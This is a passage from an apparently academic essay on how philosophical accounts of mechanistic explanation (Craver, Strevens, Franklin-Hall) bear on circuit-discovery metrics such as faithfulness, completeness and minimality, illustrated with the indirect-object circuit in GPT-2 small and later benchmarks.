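### Ranking the same parts by different measures

We can compare the measures on four parts: the steady head, the occasional head, and the name-copying head and general-purpose MLP layer from the discussion of specificity. Suppose that replacing the steady head's activity never changes the name, and that the occasional head picks the name with 2 bits of control on the prompts where it matters and has no control elsewhere, averaging 0.2 bits.

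A simple score for proportionality is the share of the information in a part's description that bears on the name. Describing which of four equally likely settings a part is in takes 2 bits, so a part with 0.2 bits of control over the name scores 10%.

| Part | Mean effect size | Specificity | Proportionality of a four-setting description | Share of prompts with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-copying head | 3.5 | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
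| General MLP layer | 3.5 | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |
| Steady head | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |
| Occasional head | 0.5 | 0.2 bits | 10% | 10% |

The name-copying head, the obvious member of the circuit, ranks first or ties for first in every column. The ranking of the other three components, whose membership is in doubt, depends on the measure. The MLP layer's effect size matches the name-copying head's and is seven times the occasional head's. The occasional head is more specific than the MLP layer but is the least stable of the four, while the steady head ties for most stable.

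Proportionality ranks the parts in the same order as specificity here only because every description has four settings. Describing the name-copying head with eight equally likely settings, by adding a distinction that makes no difference to the name, would leave its specificity at 2 bits but lower its proportionality to 67%. Proportionality depends on the description of each part, so it can't rank the parts until we choose how to describe them.

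Combining the measures doesn't produce a boundary without a further choice. Multiplying the scores gives another graded number, which depends on how much weight each measure gets. Requiring a minimum on every measure replaces one cutoff with several. One rule avoids numerical cutoffs by keeping a part unless some other part does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. In the table, that rule keeps only the name-copying head. It would keep only that head even if the head couldn't produce the behaviour alone, and it could exclude a part merely because a slightly better one existed elsewhere in the network.

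Franklin-Hall similarly concluded that proportionality, exhaustivity and stability, alone or together, do not pick out the levels of description that scientists actually use in their explanations. She considers two kinds of further constraint. One restricts explanations to variables that correspond to natural properties, which is hard to reconcile with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysical commitments. The other appeals to human interests, for example by preferring variables that people can already manipulate.

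Kinney's work, which he and Lombrozo summarise, makes the appeal to interests precise. It measures a cause's relevance by how much a person facing a particular decision would pay to learn the cause's state before acting. Someone who cares only whether the model answers "Mary" would pay nothing to learn whether the steady head was working, since the answer is the same either way. They would pay something to learn about the occasional head. This sets the boundary at zero rather than at an arbitrary number, but only for heads taken one at a time. As in the ten-part network, losing any one of several steady heads could leave the answer unchanged even if losing all of them would change it.

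## How much an explanation should include

Effect size, specificity, proportionality and stability can rank the parts of a network, but they don't determine how far down the ranking an explanation should go. Another approach is to ask what makes an explanation good. Craver's answer in 2007 was that a good explanation of a mechanism describes all the components relevant to the phenomenon and only those. This combines two norms. Explanatory completeness requires every relevant detail, and explanatory minimality requires leaving out whatever makes no relevant difference. (Circuit researchers use the words "completeness" and "minimality" for numerical tests of a circuit, which are a separate matter.)

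The two norms agree if each part is either relevant or irrelevant, but they conflict if relevance comes in degrees. In the ten-part network, the four parts with the largest contributions supply 3.5 of the 4.0 logit difference, or 87.5%. An explanation that names only those four omits six parts that each make a small, repeatable difference. Naming all ten gives equal weight to the part that adds 0.02 and the part that adds 1.6.

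Setting a minimum effect removes the conflict, but an explanation can satisfy Craver's norm whatever minimum we choose, so we can't use the norm to choose one.

### More detail and more relevant detail

Critics have accused Craver and other mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. The accusation arose partly from Craver's assessment of Hodgkin and Huxley's model of how a nerve cell fires. The model included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but it didn't specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver concluded that the model was only a "mechanism sketch" and fell short as an explanation. Critics replied that leaving out detail often does an explanation no harm and sometimes improves it.

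Craver denies holding the view that the critics attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he answers that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver 2023) defends only a weaker requirement, that an explanation of how something works must describe at least some of its inner workings. Saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" merely redescribes what the pill does. Similarly, saying that GPT-2 small has a capacity to choose the name that occurs only once doesn't explain how it chooses "Mary".

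That requirement sets a minimum. For the maximum, Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the mechanism itself should be the standard. A fully complete model would describe all the relevant parts, activities and organisation, and nothing irrelevant, which they call "Salmon completeness" after Wesley Salmon. Adding detail therefore makes a model more complete only if the detail is relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, a model that falls short of Salmon completeness can still explain, and need not be deficient for the purpose at hand.

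This reply works well for worms. A description of the gut adds no relevant detail to an account of the worm's retreat. The reply is much weaker for a dense network, where nearly every head and MLP layer makes some difference to nearly every output. If any difference counts as relevant, then "more relevant parts" means almost the same as "more parts" there, and the reply leads back to the view that Craver denies holding. Like proportionality, the reply still excludes needless detail about each part.

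The entry on mechanisms notes that some philosophers deny there is any fact about exactly which components are relevant. It suggests treating completeness as relative, so that we can call one model more complete than another without knowing what a finished one would contain. This works when one model includes everything in the other and more. An account that names the five largest parts of the ten-part network is more complete than one that names the four largest. But suppose one account names the four largest parts, which supply 87.5% of the logit difference, and another names the nine parts other than the largest, which supply only 60%. We can't say which account is more complete without first deciding whether to judge by the number of parts or by the size of their effect.

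### Why this rather than that

Craver and Kaplan also argued that a mechanist explains why one thing happened rather than another, and that a detail is relevant if it bears on that difference. This makes the choice of measure explicit, because asking why the model produced "Mary" rather than "milk" calls for a different measure from asking why it produced "Mary" rather than "John".

A contrast can also serve as a cutoff. If someone asks why the ten-part network's logit difference is 4.0 rather than 3.98 or less, all ten parts are relevant, because ablating any one of them would lower it that far. If the question is why the logit difference is above 3.2 rather than below it, only the two largest parts are relevant when parts are ablated one at a time, because ablating either lowers it to 3.0 or less and ablating any other part leaves it at 3.4 or more. Putting the size of effect that matters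 in the question lets others see and dispute it, which is better than burying a cutoff in a method, though somebody still has to choose the question.

Even philosophers sympathetic to mechanisms have objected to treating the phenomenon being explained as a contrast. Mechanists usually think of a phenomenon as something that happens, such as a cell contracting. The model's producing "Mary" is such an event, but its producing "Mary" rather than "John" isn't a further event that parts of the network could make up.

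If each contrast is a phenomenon with its own mechanism, GPT-2 small also has tens of thousands of mechanisms for producing one word. It chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so an output of "Mary" can be contrasted with 50,256 alternatives.

The parts that account for a contrast don't necessarily form a working mechanism. A signal from one head may account for the difference between "Mary" and "John", while everything before and after that head works the same way in both cases. The head explains the difference, but it couldn't produce a name by itself.

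A natural repair is to treat the phenomenon as an ordinary event and put the contrast in the question asked about it. The network then has one mechanism for producing "Mary", and different parts of it are relevant to different questions. To find the parts relevant to a question, one compares the mechanism in the two contrasted cases and looks for the changes that would turn one into the other, much as one can measure the difference between two words by counting the letters that have to change.

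Comparing activity between the two cases could give a short list of neurons in a worm where only a few fire in one case and not the other. In a transformer, the list would include nearly every head, for the same reason that nearly every head passes Craver's top-down condition. To shorten the list, researchers would need a rule for how large a change must be to count.

The same difficulty arises when an explanation moves down to smaller parts. Activity in the brain's hippocampus is relevant to spatial memory, but interactions between the quarks inside it are not, so relevance must end somewhere in between. A single attention head in GPT-2 small contains 196,608 weights. Changing any one of them would usually change the head's output slightly, and therefore the logit difference, so a test that counts any difference as relevant gives no reason to stop at the head.

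### Which parts to cite

Choosing a contrast doesn't settle how to divide the system either. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have not explained how to tell good mechanistic models from bad ones. She illustrates the problem with four models of a neuron releasing neurotransmitter when its receiving end is exposed to neurotransmitter.

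Of four models of the same process in a neuron, only the textbook model, which cites channels, membranes and ions, looks like an acceptable explanation. The second wrongly cites as a cause a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the process but has no effect on it. The third divides the neuron into four chunks from one end to the other and describes how each changes the next. The fourth describes every atom. Yet all four describe organised parts that change in regular ways, and all but the second are true to the causal order.

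Franklin-Hall reconstructs three standards that mechanists could use to rule out inadequate explanations: describe causes, divide the system into its proper parts, and choose the right level. The second and third standards don't specify how to identify the proper parts or the right level. She concludes that the mechanists have not moved beyond the slogan that "some explanations show how things work".

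Researchers can easily build the same four models of GPT-2 small. The vibration corresponds to a head whose output no later part uses. The four chunks correspond to a model in which layers 1 to 3 pass a state to layers 4 to 6, and so on. The atoms correspond to the full list of weights. Ablation exposes the idle head, so the causal standard handles that case quite well. But it doesn't favour heads over blocks of three layers or single weights, since all of them have effects.

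Attention heads aren't necessarily the right parts to use in an explanation just because the designers of transformers built them as separate units. The designers also built layers, and training may have spread one job over several heads.

### Removing what the effect does not need

Michael Strevens's kairetic account, set out in *Depth* (2008), begins with all the physical influences on an event. One writes them down as premises from which it follows that the event occurs, in an order that mirrors the causes. One then deletes every premise the conclusion doesn't need and weakens the others wherever a weaker premise is enough. The premises that remain describe what made a difference to the event.

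The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a breaking window. A vast number of physical influences affect only the exact way the glass shatters, so an explanation of why it shattered at all leaves them out. This is a principled way to omit detail, because the choice depends on what someone wants to explain, not on how small the detail is.

Suppose we apply it to the ten-part network, with "Mary is ahead of John" as the event. Each of the ten premises states what one part contributes. If we delete the premise about the smallest part, the conclusion no longer follows, because the remaining premises allow that part to contribute −100. We can only weaken the premise, to something like "this part subtracts no more than 3.9". So a strict reading keeps all ten parts, though it requires much less detail about them.

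Circuit researchers usually instead treat a deleted part as contributing nothing (or its average) and ask whether the remaining parts are enough. By that test, we can delete all but one part, since every contribution is positive and any one part on its own puts "Mary" ahead. But which part remains depends on the order of deletion. There are ten minimal explanations with one part each, including one that contains only the part worth 0.02. If we count every part that appears in some minimal explanation, we include all ten again.

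The result still depends on the order of deletion when the event to be explained is more demanding. Suppose we want to explain why the logit difference is at least 3.5. If we delete parts from the smallest upwards, the four largest remain, and they add up to exactly 3.5. If we delete the parts worth 0.3 and 0.2 first, eight parts remain that also add up to 3.5, so none of them can be deleted. Neither set contains an unnecessary part, so minimality in Strevens's sense doesn't pick out a single circuit.

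Strevens adds two restrictions that matter for networks. One is that the causes an explanation groups together must be close to one another in their underlying physics. A rock can break a window and so can a sonic boom, but "a rock or a sonic boom" doesn't explain why a particular window broke. By analogy, two circuits that produce "Mary" in quite different ways shouldn't be merged into one just because they have the same output.

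The other restriction concerns what an explanation may take for granted. Scientists often treat part of a causal story as a black box, which Strevens calls a framework. An interpretability researcher does this by leaving all the MLP layers running normally and asking only which heads are needed. The resulting circuit explains the choice of name, given that the MLP layers work normally. It doesn't show that those layers are irrelevant, and on Strevens's view the explanation would be deeper if it included how they work.

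### Leaving out detail by abstraction

An explanation can be shortened by deleting parts or by keeping them and describing them more abstractly. Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013), argue that patterns of connection can explain how a mechanism behaves without the specifics of its parts. Their example comes from research on network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur in many biological networks. In one motif, a gene switches on a target both directly and through a second gene, and the target responds only when both signals arrive. Regardless of what the genes are made of, the target doesn't respond to brief signals, because the slower route has no time to act.

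Boone and Piccinini go further in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016). They hold that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction and doesn't require maximal detail. An explanation of a general phenomenon should pick out the components, causal powers and organisation that produce it in general. Suppose one head in a network adds 0.02 to the logit difference when the sentence mentions a store and subtracts 0.02 when it mentions a park. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, the head's average effect is zero, and an explanation of the general phenomenon of choosing the name that occurs once can reasonably leave it out. The same argument doesn't justify leaving out a head that adds 0.02 on every sentence.

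Any explanation of a complex system has to abstract away some detail. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that without simplification a model of the brain may become as complex as the brain itself, a problem philosophers call Bonini's paradox. Neural networks are an extreme case, because anyone with a network's weights already has a perfect model of it, the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe and change such a network exactly and still not understand it.

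One paper connects understanding with compression. In its account, we understand data when we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce or predict it. Shortness isn't enough, since a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. A companion paper evaluates the field's methods by explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. If brevity and accuracy both count as virtues, a circuit with four parts can be better for its brevity and a circuit with ten for its accuracy.

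### When omission adds information

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* argues that more information always improves an explanation, and that omitting a detail helps only when the omission adds information.

The basis of an explanation states what happened, and the link is a conditional that connects it to the result. Suppose Bob coughed during a concert and annoyed the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. In the link, "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. In the basis, "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". The best explanation therefore names Bob in the basis but not in the link.

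A small circuit gives a more informative explanation if the explanation holds whatever the omitted parts do. For example, the claim that the model answers "Mary" whenever the four largest parts of the ten-part network contribute 3.5 between them is more informative than the same claim restricted to one particular state of the other six. But it is true only if those six can never subtract as much as 3.5. Replacing them with their average activity supports only the weaker claim that the model answers "Mary" when they are at their average. To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would have to vary the omitted parts over their normal range and check that the answer stays the same.

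The argument supports listing what all ten parts did in the basis, but it gives no reason to stop there. "Bob coughed in a green tie" contains more information than "Bob coughed", even though the tie has nothing to do with the conductor's annoyance. The paper acknowledges that relevance plays no role in its account. We can therefore use informativeness to judge when leaving something out of the link is worthwhile, but we still need a standard of relevance for what goes into the basis.

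### A circuit that recovers 87 per cent

We can try these norms on Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference with 26 heads, or about 1% of the total if each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence. What the norms imply about the remaining 13% of the logit difference depends on how it arises, which an average doesn't show.

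Suppose that the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt, so that a circuit recovering 87% averages 3.48. The missing 0.52 could arise in several ways:

| Source of the missing 0.52 | Circuit's logit difference | Has completeness been violated? | Does the circuit account for the answer "Mary"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small parts that all help a little | 3.48 on every prompt | Yes, by many small omissions | Yes, on every prompt |
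| A mechanism that only some prompts use | 4.0 on 87 prompts in 100, 0 on the other 13 | Yes, by a whole mechanism | Only on the 87 |
| Two large omitted parts, one adding 2.00 and one subtracting 1.48 | 3.48 on every prompt | Yes, by two major components | Yes, on every prompt |

By Craver and Kaplan's standard, all three circuits are incomplete. They can still count as explanations, but there is more to find. The last circuit is missing the most, although it has the same score as the others.

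Strevens's procedure allows more to be left out when the event to be explained is the answer "Mary". In the first case, the small parts affect only how strongly the model prefers "Mary", much as some influences affect only how the window shatters. In the last case, the circuit's 3.48 is enough to put "Mary" ahead even if the part that subtracts 1.48 acts without the other large part. The procedure would therefore leave out both large parts, although a researcher editing the model would want to know about them. The second circuit fails on 13 prompts in 100 because it gives the two names equal scores.

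Asking which contrasts a circuit explains separates the cases in a similar way. The first circuit explains why the answer is "Mary" rather than "John", but not why the value is 4.0 rather than 3.48. In the second case, a mechanism is missing, and no choice of tolerance helps because for some prompts the circuit doesn't explain even the choice between names.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the intermediate steps match too. The 87% measures only behavioural faithfulness. A circuit could recover all of the logit difference while its later heads worked in a way they never do in the full model, perhaps because ablating the rest had changed their inputs. It would then be less faithful as an explanation than a circuit that recovered 87% using the same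 steps as the full model. Explanatory faithfulness also comes in degrees, because they define it by how closely the steps match, and their definition sets no threshold for a close enough match.

Their account assumes that each network has an ideal explanation, given in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They also hold that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, and it remains a conjecture that people can.

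How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms. Practical purposes can require more than they seem to. Someone who wants a rough idea of how GPT-2 small chooses names can accept an explanation that leaves out 13% of the behavior on every prompt. But if a monitor for harmful outputs works perfectly on 87 of 100 inputs, the 13 it fails on could be the ones that lead to harmful outputs.

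## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of a circuit

The 87% figure comes from one of three numerical tests, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality, that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Later researchers have mostly kept the names but often use them for different measurements.

Let $M$ be the whole model, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, and $K$ a set of parts that the experimenter removes. For any set of parts $S$, $F(S)$ is the average logit difference over many test sentences when the parts in $S$ run normally and the experimenter replaces all the others with their average activity. $F(M)$ is the intact model's logit difference, $F(\mathcal{C})$ is the circuit's, and $F(\mathcal{C} \setminus K)$ is the circuit's after the experimenter also removes $K$.

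- A circuit is faithful if $F(M)$ and $F(\mathcal{C})$ are close.
- It is complete if $F(\mathcal{C} \setminus K)$ and $F(M \setminus K)$ are close for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- It is minimal if, for every part $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of its other parts such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference, meaning that $|F(\mathcal{C} \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(\mathcal{C} \setminus K)|$ is large.

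The completeness test compares the circuit and the model after the same set of parts, $K$, is removed from both. When $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness test, so every complete circuit is also faithful. In the minimality test, the experimenter may remove other parts before testing a part $v$, because $v$ may make no difference until the parts that can replace it are gone.

"Close" and "large" imply cutoffs but don't specify numbers. Anyone who runs the tests has to choose the numbers, which is the same kind of decision as choosing a cutoff on effect size.

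### A part that can take over for another

Suppose that a network has three parts, A, B and C, each worth 1 when it works and 0 when the experimenter ablates it. Its output, which stands in for the logit difference, is

$$3 \times \max(A, B) + C$$

| Parts still working | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 |
| A and C, or B and C | 4 |
| A and B, or either of them alone | 3 |
| C alone | 1 |
| None | 0 |

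The circuit {A, C} gives an output of 4, like the whole network, so it is perfectly faithful. It is also minimal, because removing A lowers its output by 3 and removing C lowers it by 1. But it is not complete. If the experimenter removes A from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit's output falls to 1, while the network's stays at 4 because B compensates, which leaves a gap of 3.

The circuit {A, B, C} is the whole network, so the two behave identically whichever parts are removed from both. B also passes minimality because, although removing it alone changes nothing, removing it once A is gone lowers the output from 4 to 1. An experimenter who ablated one part at a time would find an effect only for C, because A and B each compensate for the loss of the other.

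These tests don't show whether B is normally active. If B were inactive while A works and became active only when A fails, every row of the table would stay the same, and B would still pass minimality with a score of 3. Kaiser's condition that a component must act while the mechanism runs would exclude this B but include one that always works alongside A.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use an experiment that can distinguish the two cases. They remove a part while holding some of the later parts at the values they had in the undamaged network. If B was silent, holding it there stops it from taking over, so removing A lowers performance by 3. If B was working all along, holding it there preserves its contribution, so removing A doesn't lower performance.

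When the parts' effects are additive, the completeness test gives no information beyond faithfulness. In the ten-part network, the circuit of the four largest parts falls short of the model by 0.5, and removing any of these parts from both leaves the gap at 0.5. The test also misses two omitted parts whose effects cancel, because $K$, the set of removed parts, never contains either of them.

### The scores of the indirect-object circuit

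Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task backwards from the output and found three "name mover" heads that copy the indirect object's name to the end of the sentence. When they removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name movers".

The backups also affect the output of the undamaged model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activity of the backups as a group lowers the logit difference by 0.74, while replacing that of the name movers lowers it by only 0.14. When they averaged over experiments that held various later heads fixed, the drops were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Ranking heads by ordinary effect size, without holding later heads fixed, would therefore put the backups above the name movers.

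The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The last column gives the range of minimality scores within each class, in units of logit difference.

| Class | Heads | What they do | Minimality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has appeared before | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about a word to the position after it | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repeat in a second way | 0.24 to 1.15 |
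| S-inhibition | 4 | Keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | 0.04 to 0.42 |

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced each omitted head's activity with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The intact model's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the intact model's.

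They removed only heads and left the MLP layers running. Removing every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do the task without them. Even a perfect completeness score would therefore show only that the list of heads was complete.

A circuit half the size, with 13 heads, is more faithful, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor it. It leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and three other heads, and its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's. Omitting heads that lower the logit difference along with heads that raise it can bring the total closer to the model's, which may have happened here.

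The completeness test only partly separates the two circuits. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues looked for damaging ones in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search that built a subset one head at a time. The random and whole-class removals produced only small gaps for the full circuit but showed that the smaller one was incomplete.

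The greedy search found large gaps for both circuits. The largest for the full circuit was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. With a gap that large, the odds in favour of "Mary" differ by a factor of about 22 between the circuit and the model when the same heads are removed from both. One of the subsets it found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and this mixture makes it hard to tell what the circuit is missing. The circuit fails completeness as defined, and the good results from ten random subsets are weak evidence because there are 67 million possible subsets.

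For minimality, they looked for one suitable $K$ for each head, usually the rest of its class. Every head passed, with scores from 0.04 to 1.30, or about 1% to 37% of the model's logit difference. Because each head has its own $K$, these scores don't rank the heads by importance. A head can also pass if it lowers the logit difference, because the test counts the size of the change regardless of direction. For example, removing one of the name movers after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

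The two cutoffs are poorly matched. A head that contributes 1% of the logit difference is important enough to include, yet the circuit counts as faithful with 13% missing. Eleven omitted heads contributing 0.04 each would account for almost all of the missing 0.46, and there would be as much reason to include each of them as the two weakest backups. In the ten-part network, a 1% minimality cutoff would include nine of the ten parts.

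In a larger model, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found no head that was necessary by itself. They studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, labels a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples. Their measure, the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. They point out that a head could still pass the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, because that test allows other heads to be removed first, but they didn't run it. Removing all the heads that look up the matching label lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing a random group of the same size didn't lower it.

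### Completeness as what the rest of the model can do

Researchers who can't search every subset often make a single comparison instead. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first rescale faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{F(\mathcal{C}) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated one. Using the ablated model as the zero point matters when that model still has some preference for the right answer. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the circuit's is 3.48 and the ablated model's is 1.0, the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference but only 83% of the gap between the ablated and full models.

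They then measure completeness by removing the circuit and calculating the same score for everything outside it. The ideal is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task. In the three-part network, removing the circuit {A, C} leaves B, which alone gives 3 out of 4. The score is 0.75, so the circuit's omission of B is obvious.

The same comparison can miss parts that have to work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, as with A and B, while an AND gate needs all of them. A circuit can be faithful with only one input from each OR gate. Removing one input from an AND gate is enough to disable it, so a circuit could pass the removal test while containing just one of the gate's two inputs.

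Chen and colleagues conclude that, to pass both tests, a circuit must include every input to both kinds of gate. Their proof assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, and the conclusion can fail when gates share inputs. Suppose a network outputs 3 whenever at least two of its three parts are working. The circuit containing the first two parts outputs 3, so its faithfulness is 1. The third part alone outputs 0, so the circuit's completeness score is also perfect. Yet the circuit omits a part with the same role as the other two. The subset test detects this omission because, when the first part is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 3.

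Marks and colleagues used their scores to compare circuits of sparse features with circuits of neurons. They tested Pythia-70M on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly features, recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed the performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. But the circuit they examined in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had set a fairly high cutoff on effect size to keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand.

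Minimality has changed meaning too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures it as the fraction of the network's edges that a circuit contains, which doesn't test whether each edge is needed. A circuit with ten useful edges and ten useless ones scores better than a circuit with thirty useful ones. It is harder to determine whether a circuit is the smallest that would suffice than to measure its size.

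*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest available proxy for whether a circuit follows the same algorithm as the model, but says it takes too much computation to measure. Faithfulness on a single input is much weaker evidence, since a circuit of ten edges may match the model on that input by coincidence. An average over many inputs is more reliable, but errors can cancel if the experimenter averages the circuit's and the model's scores before comparing them. A circuit that scores 2.0 too high on half the sentences and 2.0 too low on the rest would then have a gap of zero.

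### What the scores owe to the method of ablation

The same circuit can score well or badly depending on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes, so connections between the circuit's heads stayed active even if they weren't part of the circuit.

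Gao and Gao found that the result of a faithfulness test could depend entirely on the values that replaced the omitted heads' activity. When they used averages over ordinary text, their circuit of 67 heads kept none of the model's margin, and random heads did no worse. When they used averages over prompts that resembled the test prompts and had the same pair of labels, the test could distinguish a good circuit from a random one. An enlarged circuit of 79 heads then kept about 60% of the margin.

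When Gao and Gao added another 110 heads, the circuit did much better than the intact model. On one kind of label, the model's margin was 0.55 and the circuit's was 0.89 higher, about 2.6 times as large. Some of the heads left out of the circuit had been working against the right answer. Gao and Gao regard the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the other heads there no longer does any harm. But it isn't faithful by the definition of Wang and colleagues, which counts a gap of 0.89 against a circuit whether it does better or worse than the model. Heads that work against the right answer help explain why the model's margin is only 0.55, but not how the model finds the right label.

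### Scores over many circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both of these purposes, and their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a separate score for each. A method for finding circuits has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to 100%. Let $f(k)$ be the rescaled faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The two scores are areas on a graph of $f$ against $k$:

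$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task more strongly, even if they outperform the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures any departure from the model, so its ideal value is 0. If every circuit in a series had a faithfulness of 1.5, the CPR would be 1.5 and the CMD 0.5. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 0.5, the CMD would be the same but the CPR would be 0.5. CPR is therefore more useful for finding the parts that promote a behaviour, and CMD for finding the whole algorithm, including the parts that inhibit the behaviour.

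Averaging over circuit sizes avoids choosing a single cutoff on effect size. It also replaces a separate minimality test, since a method scores better if its small circuits already work. But it rewards smallness only weakly, because sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges get half the weight in the average and sizes below 1% get a hundredth. Circuits small enough for a person to read are almost all below 1%.

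Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average on a logarithmic scale and give no credit for exceeding the model. They compare two series of circuits from one model. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards, while the other recovers nothing until the circuits include about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The late series scores higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD. The early series scores higher on the logarithmic measure, 0.76 to 0.59.

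Results from a 2025 competition based on the benchmark show that optimizing the two scores can lead to different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients. On the indirect-object task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, it has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. One series of circuits couldn't achieve both, because a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The method must have produced a separate series for each score, so what counts as its circuit for the task depends on which score the researcher wants to improve.

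Vaidyanathan and colleagues define "kill" as the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is removed, which equals 1 minus the completeness score of Marks and colleagues. Their "net" score is kill minus the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. A circuit that includes a background condition, the equivalent of a beating heart, would have a high kill score and a low net score. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best kill score on four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three. Its top-ranked heads tended to be the same from task to task. Net is the only score here that penalises a circuit for including background conditions, and it requires testing the circuit on behaviours other than the one it is supposed to explain.

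### All, only and relevant

An explanation should include all and only the relevant components. Completeness corresponds to "all" and minimality to "only". The measure $F$ and the method of ablation together define "relevant". A part is relevant if ablating it changes the average logit difference, possibly only after other parts have been ablated. A faithful circuit may still omit relevant parts or include irrelevant ones. The circuit {A, C} is perfectly faithful without B, and the whole network is perfectly faithful however many useless parts it has.

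Minimality is also a weak version of "only", because the experimenter tests each part within the circuit rather than within the full network. Removing A from the circuit {A, C} lowers performance by 3, but removing A from the full network has no effect. A high minimality score shows that the circuit depends on the part, though the full model may work without it.

None of these tests includes Craver's top-down condition, that changing the behaviour changes the part. The experimenter always changes the parts and measures the output. Wang and colleagues gathered top-down evidence separately, by recording what each head attends to during the task, but none of the scores use these recordings. In the recordings, the name movers, for example, place an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary".

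Mean ablation indirectly excludes some background components from a circuit, because it treats the constant part of a head's output as background. A component whose output never changes with the input therefore can't pass minimality.

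## Effect-size cutoffs in circuit discovery

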